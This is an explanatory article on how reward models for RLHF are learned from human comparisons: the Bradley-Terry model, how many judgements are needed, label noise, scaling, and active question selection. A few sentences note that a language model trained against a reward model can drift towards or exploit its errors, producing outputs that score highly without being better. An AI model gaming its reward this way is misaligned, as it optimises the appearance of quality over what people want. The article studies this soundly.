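# Inferring reward models from limited human feedback: how many judgements are needed, and whether people choose what they say they want

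## What a reward model learns from a human judgement

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores each output of an AI system by how much people would prefer it. Developers build one when they want a system to do something that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as giving a helpful answer or declining a dangerous request without a lecture. Most people who see two answers side by side can pick the more helpful one.

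The best-known use of such a function is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good human-written answers. They then have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to predict those verdicts. Finally, the language model produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it can drift towards outputs that score highly only through the reward model's mistakes. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, generate a dozen answers, and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases the reward model judges answers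 in place of people, who could never read everything that a system writes during training.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's verdicts on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. A judgement that records only which of two options a person prefers is called a comparison. This one contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer, without the person's reason. The preferred answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that favours length alone would fit this comparison as well as one that favours accuracy. Telling the two models apart requires further comparisons in which the longer answer loses.

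A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged, and it can do so because it starts from a trained language model. Builders usually replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The earlier layers convert a prompt and an answer into a list of numerical features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Training on comparisons sets the weights and usually adjusts the earlier layers too.

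### Why judgements are scarce

Judgements can be cheap when the task is easy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 of them cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

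Two long answers about a tax return or a mathematical proof take minutes to read, and the reader must be able to tell which is right. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract with a company that supplies such judgements. Delivery typically runs over six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. They have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The most useful judgements concern outputs from the family of models now in training, so last year's comparisons lose some of their value when a new model arrives. Lambert reports that many newcomers skip human judgements and use verdicts from other AI systems, or a reward model that somebody else has already trained.

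Money does not remove the limit on how many judgements can be collected when the aim is to learn what one particular person prefers. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. If each comparison had required a minute of reading, they would have needed fifteen hours. A researcher might accept that for a paper, but a person who wants an assistant to write emails in a familiar tone probably will not.

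### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons are verdicts and rewards are numbers, so getting from one to the other takes an assumption. Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

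where e is about 2.718. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Reward difference d | Probability of preferring A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each additional unit of reward for an option multiplies the odds that a person chooses it by e. Elo ratings in chess use a similar idea, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

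Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to estimate reward differences from people's choices. Suppose that people compare A with B ten times and A wins seven. The probability of one such sequence of results is p⁷ × (1 − p)³, where p is the chance that A wins a single comparison, and this expression is largest at p = 0.7. The odds are then 7 to 3, and since d is the natural logarithm of the odds, the estimated reward difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85. This method, called maximum-likelihood estimation, chooses the rewards that make the observed judgements most probable. With only ten comparisons the estimate is imprecise, because a difference of 0.85 makes the results only about 2.3 times as probable as no difference would. The next section covers how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If A wins all ten comparisons, the odds are 10 to 0 and their logarithm is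 infinite, so the estimate grows without limit unless the fitting procedure penalises extreme values.

With more than two options, the model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A scores one unit above B, and B one unit above C, then A scores two units above C and should be chosen over it 88% of the time. This step is the main reason the method needs fewer judgements, but it also creates much of the method's risk, because the predictions are only as accurate as the assumption behind them.

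Christiano and colleagues adjusted the plain formula because it implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two options grows, whereas tired or distracted people press the wrong button at a fairly steady rate. They assumed that the person answers at random in 10% of cases. At a difference of 5, this correction lowers A's chance of being chosen from 99% to 94%, and the chance can never rise above 95%.

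Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the differences unchanged: (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 give A a 73% chance of being chosen, as do rewards of 101.2 and 100.2, and no number of comparisons can show which pair is correct. A score of 4.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to another score. People also nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing the predictions for those comparisons. This does no harm when picking the best of a dozen answers to one question, but a developer who discards every answer below some fixed score, whatever the prompt, is relying on information that the comparisons don't contain.

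The size of the estimated difference between A and B measures how reliably people choose A over B, which may differ from how much they care. Someone with a mild preference for British spelling may choose it every time, and the estimated difference will be very large. A patient torn between two treatments may care a great deal and still choose each one half the time. When many people supply the comparisons, A may win 73% of the time because everyone wavers, or because 73 people in 100 always choose A and the others never do, and the estimated difference is the same in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading a pooled score as a neutral "human preference", since the score depends on whose comparisons were included and how they were combined.

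Real judgements do not have to fit the formula. For example, people might prefer poem A to poem B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No three rewards can reproduce those probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the standard fitting procedure then targets the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data, so more frequent pairs count for more. If each pair of poems comes up equally often, the closest fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. People would appear indifferent between the poems, and the developer could not tell from the scores that their choices followed a strong pattern.

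Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the formula holds exactly. A developer draws the "preferred" answers from one source and the "rejected" answers from another, independently of each other. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the first source to its probability in the second. This holds even if no person has judged the answers, so a good statistical fit alone is poor evidence that a reward model has captured what somebody wants.

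### Origins

Several disciplines worked out parts of this method long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from what people buy, since nobody can observe the satisfaction a purchase brings. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to Zermelo in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Marketing researchers later developed conjoint analysis, in which they show people invented products, such as flights with different prices, legroom and departure times, and work out from the answers how much weight each feature carries. Fitting a reward model with a fixed set of features is the same kind of calculation, but with thousands of features taken from a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement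 Learning For Economics* points out that economists would recognise this fitting step as estimating a choice model.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the method to larger problems than earlier researchers, who had mostly learned rewards for small problems, often from features they had coded by hand. They fitted neural networks to the comparisons and kept collecting new ones while the system trained. On eight simulated robotics tasks, their method came close to matching training on the true reward with 700 comparisons. It did less well on Atari games. On most of them, human comparisons worked about as well as machine-generated ones or slightly worse, and in Q*bert the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Comparisons also trained the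 system much better than scores did on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. Later developers applied the procedure to language models, and some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, now fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, like those collected in a conjoint study, from revealed preferences, like those of Samuelson's shoppers, who spent real money. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting when the answer has no consequences for them, whether in a written wish, a rating or a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices or behaviour that do have consequences for the person. Ticking the flight with more legroom in a survey is evidence of a stated preference, and paying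 the extra fare is evidence of a revealed one.

In this usage, a paid annotator's comparison of two AI answers is closer to a stated preference. The annotator did not need the answer, will not act on it, and usually earns the same whichever one they pick. Some AI papers still use the language of revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour in the economists' revealed-preference tradition, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, list RLHF among methods that suffer from "Preferences revealed only through limited choices". An annotator's click is a choice and reveals something in the everyday sense, but it lacks the consequence that makes a purchase good evidence of preference. "Stating" is the better word, and Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 when they wrote that the human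 takes part "by stating their preferences".

Some comparisons fall in between. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. A user who will continue a task with the chosen answer has a small stake in choosing well.

Annotators have a stake in their answers too, because a company can check them against labels written by its own designers and drop people who disagree too often. The safe answer is therefore the one the designers would pick, whatever the annotator prefers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make clear what they want from annotators, and separates three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, as a representative sample of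 the public whose verdict counts because of who they are. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, also leaves open whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object to the whole practice on the grounds that even an annotator who sincerely reports a personal view may have no settled preference to report.

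The wording of the task largely determines what a reward model learns from a human judgement. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", and a third common form asks which answer the annotator prefers. The same person could judge the same two answers differently depending on the question. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn judgements from any of these questions into rewards, but only the third question arguably measures what the annotator wants.

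## How many judgements a reward model needs

How much we can learn from a comparison depends on which two options are compared. Suppose a reward model has one feature, such as an answer's length in hundreds of words, and one weight w, which we estimate by fitting the model. An answer's reward is w times its length. If one answer is longer than the other by x, their rewards differ by wx, and from this difference the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability p that a person picks the longer one.

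Statisticians measure what an observation teaches about a number like w by its Fisher information. If the person picks the longer answer, the log-probability of that choice is log p, and its slope with respect to w is x(1 − p). If the person picks the shorter answer, the slope is −xp. A steep slope means that a small change in w would make the choice noticeably more or less probable. Fisher information is the average squared slope:

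p × x²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × x²p² = x²p(1 − p)

The information from one comparison is the squared feature difference times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given one of the two options. It is largest when the choice is evenly balanced. Information adds up over independent comparisons. Once there are enough comparisons, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table assumes a true weight of 1.

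| Feature difference x | Chance of picking the longer answer | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 82 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 37 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | about 180 |

Near-identical answers teach little because the choice is close to a coin flip whatever the weight. At a difference of 0.2, a weight of 1 predicts that the person picks the longer answer 55% of the time and a weight of 0.5 predicts 52%, so telling the two weights apart takes a great many choices. Lopsided pairs also teach little, because the person nearly always picks the longer answer under either weight. At a difference of 6, the predictions are 99.8% and 95%. At a difference of 2.4, they are 92% and 77%, which a few dozen comparisons can tell apart. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the lopsided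 case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

A difference of 2.4 is the most informative only when the weight is 1. When the weight is 2, the most informative difference is 1.2. The best pair therefore depends on the weight the developer is trying to find, which is one reason to choose each new pair based on the answers so far.

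Near-ties are harder to avoid when the developer needs to know which of two particular answers is better. If one answer wins 73% of the time, about 20 comparisons of that pair are enough for a 95% interval that excludes a tie, provided the results match that rate. If it wins 55% of the time, about 390 are needed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) bases its estimate of the number of labels on the ratio of the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference to the size of that difference. The number needed is therefore small if every pair has a clear winner and grows without limit as the closest pair approaches a tie.

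### Small samples

The example of seven wins in ten gave an estimated reward difference of 0.85. Each comparison of the same two answers carries p(1 − p) = 0.21 units of information about that difference, so ten carry 2.1 and the standard error is 0.69. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. This means A's true chance of winning could be anywhere from 38% to 90%, so the developer cannot rule out that people prefer B. With 70 wins in 100, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.3.

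Three wins in three, like ten in ten, give an infinite estimate. The usual remedy is a prior, which is an assumption about plausible values made before seeing any data. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. The developer then picks the difference d that maximises

log-probability of the choices − d² / 2s²

where s is the standard deviation of the prior. The second term is a penalty on large values, and many machine-learning programs include the same penalty without calling it a prior. With s = 1, three wins in three give an estimate of 0.88, which predicts that A will win 71% of future comparisons. With s = 2 the estimate is 1.76 and the prediction 85%. The data are the same in both cases, so with three judgements the developer's assumption decides much of the answer.

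A normal prior with standard deviation s adds 1/s² to the information, as Shen and colleagues note for the general case. With s = 1, it adds as much information as four comparisons between evenly matched answers. The prior therefore has a large effect when there are three judgements but little effect when there are a hundred. For 70 wins in 100, it moves the estimate from 0.85 to 0.81.

### Many weights at once

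A reward model built on a language model has thousands of features, and the comparisons have to determine a weight for each. If the two answers being compared never differ on a feature, the comparisons give no information about its weight, however many people make. If the answers always differ by the same amount in accuracy as in length, the comparisons determine only the sum of those two weights.

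Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how the error depends on the number of features k and the number of comparisons n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

For a 5% chance of failure, log(1/δ) is about 3, which is much smaller than the number of features, k, in any realistic model. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features while keeping the same error takes twice as many.

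The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features that stay fixed during fitting, that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that both the features and the weights have a maximum size. Most developers adjust the features during training, which breaks the first assumption. The factor C grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, because comparisons between answers with very different rewards carry little information.

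Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. If C were 1, an error of 0.1 would take about 77,000 comparisons for that GPT-2 and 1.2 million for GPT-3, against roughly 1,000 for a model with ten hand-picked features. Only the ratios between these figures are reliable, because the theory does not give a value for C. The totals are also probably too high for language models. Zhu and colleagues point out that the features of meaningful text usually vary along far fewer directions than their number suggests, and a penalty on the weights keeps those along the unused directions close to zero.

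The "error" in this bound is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the pairs that people compared. A small error guarantees good predictions only for similar pairs, a limitation statisticians call the problem of coverage.

Poor coverage is most harmful when a system picks the highest-scoring answer. An answer that appears in only one comparison and happens to win it can get an enormous score, as in the case of three wins in three, and the system will choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a system that trusts the maximum-likelihood rewards falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. If the system instead lowers each score by an amount that grows with the uncertainty in that score, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They suggest that the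 usual penalty for drifting from the earlier language model helps similarly, by keeping the system near answers that the data cover.

They also prove a lower bound. Let Λ measure how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best answers. If there are more than six features and enough comparisons, then for any method of choosing answers, there is a problem with that coverage or better on which the shortfall is at least a constant times Λ√(k/n). No fitting procedure can therefore beat this rate in the worst case. Doubling Λ raises the bound as much as discarding three-quarters of the comparisons, so a developer may gain more from comparing a wider range of answers than from buying more judgements of familiar ones.

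### Pretrained features and existing reward models

Training more weights requires more comparisons, so developers who have few comparisons often freeze the pretrained network and train only a small scoring component on top, called a head. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) describes a typical head that has fewer than 600,000 parameters and trains in minutes on an ordinary processor. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) attaches several heads to one frozen network, averages their scores, and uses the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty.

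*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) found that freezing lowered a reward model's held-out accuracy when it was trained on 8,000 comparisons. Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly.

| Method | Test data like the training data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, trained head | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
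| Whole network trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Whole network trained, with a constraint on its features | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

The frozen model did worse than the fully trained one on familiar material but better on one of the two unfamiliar tests. According to the paper, the frozen model can do better because full training on a small dataset distorts useful pretrained features, but full training can overtake it when comparisons are plentiful. The constrained version did best on all three tests, so a developer with 8,000 comparisons can have flexibility and still protect the features.

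*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) takes this further, working with a handful of examples. The method runs a language model on a few correctly judged cases and averages the activity of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. It then applies those averages when the model scores new answers. The examples only have to indicate that politeness, for instance, is the standard to apply, because the network has already learned what politeness is. This suggests that the approach will struggle with tastes the network does not already represent.

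A developer can also save judgements by starting from an existing reward model and centring the prior on its scores instead of on zero. If that model puts A one unit above B, and the developer gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior carries 4 units of information, about as much as 20 comparisons of a pair that splits 73 to 27. This prior can mislead if the new judgements come from people with different tastes. If they choose B in seven of ten comparisons, the combined estimate still puts A ahead by 0.31 and predicts that they will choose A 58% of the time. When fitting a model to one new person, it may be safer to reuse the features identified from earlier people's comparisons and estimate the weights afresh.

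### Rankings, ties and strength of preference

People can give more information by ranking several answers than by choosing between two. A comparison of two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. Four answers can be put in 24 different orders, so ranking them carries up to 4.6 bits. The ranking takes only about twice as much reading as one comparison. The gain is smaller when some orders are obvious in advance.

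The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking of four answers as three successive choices: the person picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. OpenAI used a simpler method for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four answers. Zhu and colleagues show that both methods converge on the true weights, and that fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller error in large samples. Counting the six pairs as independent also overstates the evidence. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C, so the third pair adds no information.

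Long rankings tire people, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to stop at seven options.

Ties also carry information. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle option, so people must choose. Developers commonly discard ties. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 14 prefer A, 6 prefer B and 80 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 70% of the remaining comparisons and the estimated reward difference is 0.85, the same as if 70 people had preferred A and 30 had preferred B. A model would treat the two cases differently if it had an extra parameter for how far apart two rewards must be before people notice a difference.

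Developers also usually discard the strength of a preference. Lambert notes that the team behind the eight-point scale reduced its ratings to binary choices before training the reward model. How much information this loses depends on what the developer wants to know. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair, gave scores and wrote comments. The binary choices already carried most of the information about which answer the majority preferred, and the scores and comments added a modest amount.

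That result is close to guaranteed, since each annotator's choice is one of the votes that make up the majority. The written comments did provide about 0.9 bits of information, beyond the binary choice, about how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. A developer who wants to know which answer most people favour can therefore use binary choices, but one who has to weigh a slight gain in tone against a serious error needs to ask annotators how strong their preferences are.

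### What wrong labels cost

If annotators press the wrong button in a fraction ε of cases, the information in each comparison of evenly matched answers falls to (1 − 2ε)² of its original value. An error rate of 10% therefore raises the number of such comparisons needed by about 56%.

| Share of wrong labels | Information left | Comparisons needed to replace 100 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 |
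| 10% | 64% | about 156 |
| 25% | 25% | 400 |
| 45% | 1% | 10,000 |

*Reusing Embeddings* used an error rate of about 45% as its low-quality condition and described such labels as having minimal value. The formula is symmetrical, so labels that are always wrong are as informative as labels that are always correct, if the developer knows to reverse them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested quality against quantity on a large scale. A team at Skywork AI gathered tens of millions of comparisons from more than 40 public sources, and annotators checked a small part of them. Language models then labelled a larger part, using the annotators' verdicts as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. In an early version of this collection, training on 12 million additional unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the team's initial reward model. Training on about 290,000 filtered comparisons, or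 1.8% of the 16 million in that version, was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

The team also took comparisons that its filters had rejected, reversed their labels, and added them to the training data. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, as one would expect if many of the original labels were backwards.

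Language models supplied many of the 290,000 labels, so that figure is not a count of human judgements. The 12 million unfiltered comparisons came from a part of the collection that excluded the pairs that humans had originally labelled, so their failure is mostly evidence about unchecked machine judgements.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the team isolated the human contribution by starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and varying what annotators were given.

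| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of comparisons, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided judgements could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be noise. Part of the larger gain probably comes from better fact-checking. An annotator who runs the code before judging it reports whether it works, and several of the benchmarks test for that. The lowest of the best model's seven scores was 79.8, on PPE Preference, which tests how well a reward model predicts people's votes between chatbot answers.

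No reward model could score 100% on such a test. If people choose the more popular answer 73% of the time, even a model with their exact probabilities will be right only 73% of the time.

### How far additional comparisons help

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much a system's answers can improve with more comparisons. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n answers, and a system with no information about any others can do no better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of 2n draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of n. In the most favourable case, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations above an average answer for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, which is 500 times as many comparisons.

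They tested this with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest model, the square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best result, a plain logarithm 99.0%, a square root 80% and a straight line 57%. The first two curves fit too similarly to tell apart, but the experiment is strong evidence that the benefit of each additional comparison falls steeply.

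A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels, so the results leave out most of what makes people hard to predict. When the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels, the curve kept its shape but fitted slightly less well. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Some of the early improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

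According to the theory, further training against the reward model helps only up to a point that rises with the logarithm of n. Beyond that point, the language model increasingly exploits the reward model's errors. A developer with a tenth of the comparisons should therefore stop sooner, and cannot make up for the missing data by training longer.

Some of the human judgements a developer can collect also have to be used for testing. Measuring a held-out accuracy of about 70% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 900 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is 9 points, which is larger than any of the differences between the frozen and fully trained models above.

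Even a precise accuracy figure can mislead. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained simple heads on frozen networks that process both images and text, and found that higher accuracy on comparisons did not always lead to a better choice from a set of captions. Retraining on checked outputs from the captioning system itself improved the choice of captions but lowered accuracy on the benchmark. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best answer from those the developer's own system produces.

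## Choosing which question to ask next

A developer who can collect only 200 judgements usually has thousands of pairs of answers to choose from. Picking pairs at random is easy, but it uses some of the judgements on pairs whose winner the developer could have predicted. In active query selection, the developer instead chooses each pair by how much they expect to learn from the judgement.

### The question loop

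In active query selection, the developer keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions a person might have and scores each available pair by how much an answer would narrow that distribution. The person judges the highest-scoring pair, and the developer updates the distribution with the answer. The developer then rescores the pairs and repeats the process until the label budget runs out.

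Suppose the developer considers only two reward functions, one for a person who cares about accuracy and one for a person who cares about length, and thinks them equally likely. The person compares a short, correct answer with a long, mistaken one. Someone who cares about accuracy would pick the short answer 90% of the time, and someone who cares about length would pick it 10% of the time. The person picks the short one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person cares about accuracy rises from 0.5 to

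(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A realistic reward model has thousands of weights, so nobody can list all the possible reward functions. Software instead samples, say, 100 sets of weights, drawing the more probable sets more often. It then scores each pair it could ask about by comparing the predictions of the 100 reward functions.

### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. For an outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

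H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0 at 100%. The expected information gain from a question is

H(average predicted probability) − average of H(predicted probability)

Both averages are over the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability. The left term is the developer's uncertainty about the answer. The right term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the reward function, because people answer inconsistently. Only the difference between the two terms is information about which reward function is right.

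| Chance of picking A under each of two equally likely reward functions | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Part due to wavering (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The developer is equally unsure of the answer in the top two rows. When both reward functions predict an even split, the answer does not reduce the developer's uncertainty about which function is right, but when the predictions are 90% and 10%, it removes about half of that uncertainty.

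Scoring pairs by the uncertainty of the answer alone would rank the top two rows equally. Another simple score is disagreement, the variance of the predicted winner across the sampled reward functions, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested these two scores and information gain on simulated robots, with five ways of representing uncertainty. Information gain was the only score with which active selection matched or beat random questions in all five cases. Zhou and Biyik took the information gain formula from a 2020 robotics paper, *Asking Easy Questions*. The formula subtracts the wavering, which steers the choice away from pairs that a person would find hard whatever their preferences.

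Twenty questions could identify one reward function among a million if each yielded the maximum of 1 bit. At 0.53 bits each, it would take at least 38 questions, and questions that informative become scarce as the distribution over reward functions narrows.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

Liu and colleagues point out that when the features are fixed, fitting a reward model to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Developers can therefore use the statistical theory of experimental design, which deals with how to divide a fixed number of observations among the possible experiments. Here, each experiment is a comparison of one particular pair of answers.

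Write z for the list of feature differences in a pair. The Fisher information about one weight then becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every feature:

M = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

The standard error of the predicted reward difference for any pair is √(zᵀM⁻¹z). The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid, which is short in directions that the comparisons have covered and long in the others.

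A D-optimal design minimises the volume of this ellipsoid by maximising the determinant of M. A G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error among the pairs. Suppose a person has made 100 comparisons of answers that differ only in length and one comparison of answers that differ only in accuracy, and each comparison carries 0.2 units of information. M is then diagonal, with entries of 20 for length and 0.2 for accuracy, so its determinant is 20 × 0.2 = 4. Another question about length would raise the determinant to 4.04, while another about accuracy would raise it to 8. The standard error is 0.22 for the length weight and 2.2 for the accuracy weight, so a question about accuracy is the better choice under both criteria. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for ordinary linear regression, the two criteria lead to the same best division of the budget.

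### Pairs whose winner is unsettled

Both designs depend on how wide the uncertainty interval for each pair is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that a developer who wants to know which answer people prefer should also consider where the interval lies relative to zero. If all of it is above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval is. This table shows the difference with four invented pairs.

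| Pair | Estimated reward difference | 95% interval | Half-width of interval minus size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | −2.5 |

A rule based on the G-optimal criterion selects pair 1, which has the widest interval. Expected information gain is also higher for pair 1, at about 0.04 bits against 0.03 for pair 2, because the developer still has much to learn about the size of that difference. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, selects pair 3, where the estimate is closest to a tie. Zhao and Jun's practical rule subtracts the size of each pair's estimated difference from the half-width of its interval and selects the pair with the largest result, which here is pair 2. A positive result means that the interval includes zero, and it measures how far the interval must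 shrink before the winner is clear.

Their theoretical version decides how to divide a whole budget. It chooses the division that makes the largest value of this ratio, across all pairs, as small as possible:

standard error of the pair's reward difference / size of the pair's true reward difference

A pair with a true difference of 0.1 needs a standard error 20 times smaller than a pair with a difference of 2. The G-optimal criterion has the same numerator but no denominator, so it requires equal precision for both. Zhao and Jun also prove that, if the reward differences are bounded, the number of labels any reliable method needs is at least a constant times the smallest achievable value of the squared ratio. The constant falls steeply as the largest reward difference grows.

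Nobody knows the true differences in advance, so the procedure estimates them in rounds. It starts with a batch of G-optimal questions. In each later round it settles the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold, and concentrates on the rest. At the end it asks people all the questions from these rounds again and fits the reward model to the new answers alone, because the statistical guarantee fails when earlier answers influenced which questions were asked. Repeating the questions doubles the number of labels used in these rounds, and the practical rule skips this step.

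Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when a few pairs are close and the rest are not. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with d separate features in which each question concerns one feature. One feature has a small weight ε, and the others have weight 1. A G-optimal rule spreads its questions almost evenly and needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Their practical rule stops asking about a feature once the sign of its weight is clear, which reduces the number to one proportional to d + 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, the two rules need 1,000 and 110 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

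It is less clear that a developer should try to find the better answer in every pair. If two answers differ by 0.05 units of reward, choosing the worse one loses only those 0.05 units, but finding out which is worse can take thousands of judgements. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the answers properly, including those below the best. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how a reward model's accuracy affects the quality of the system trained on it.

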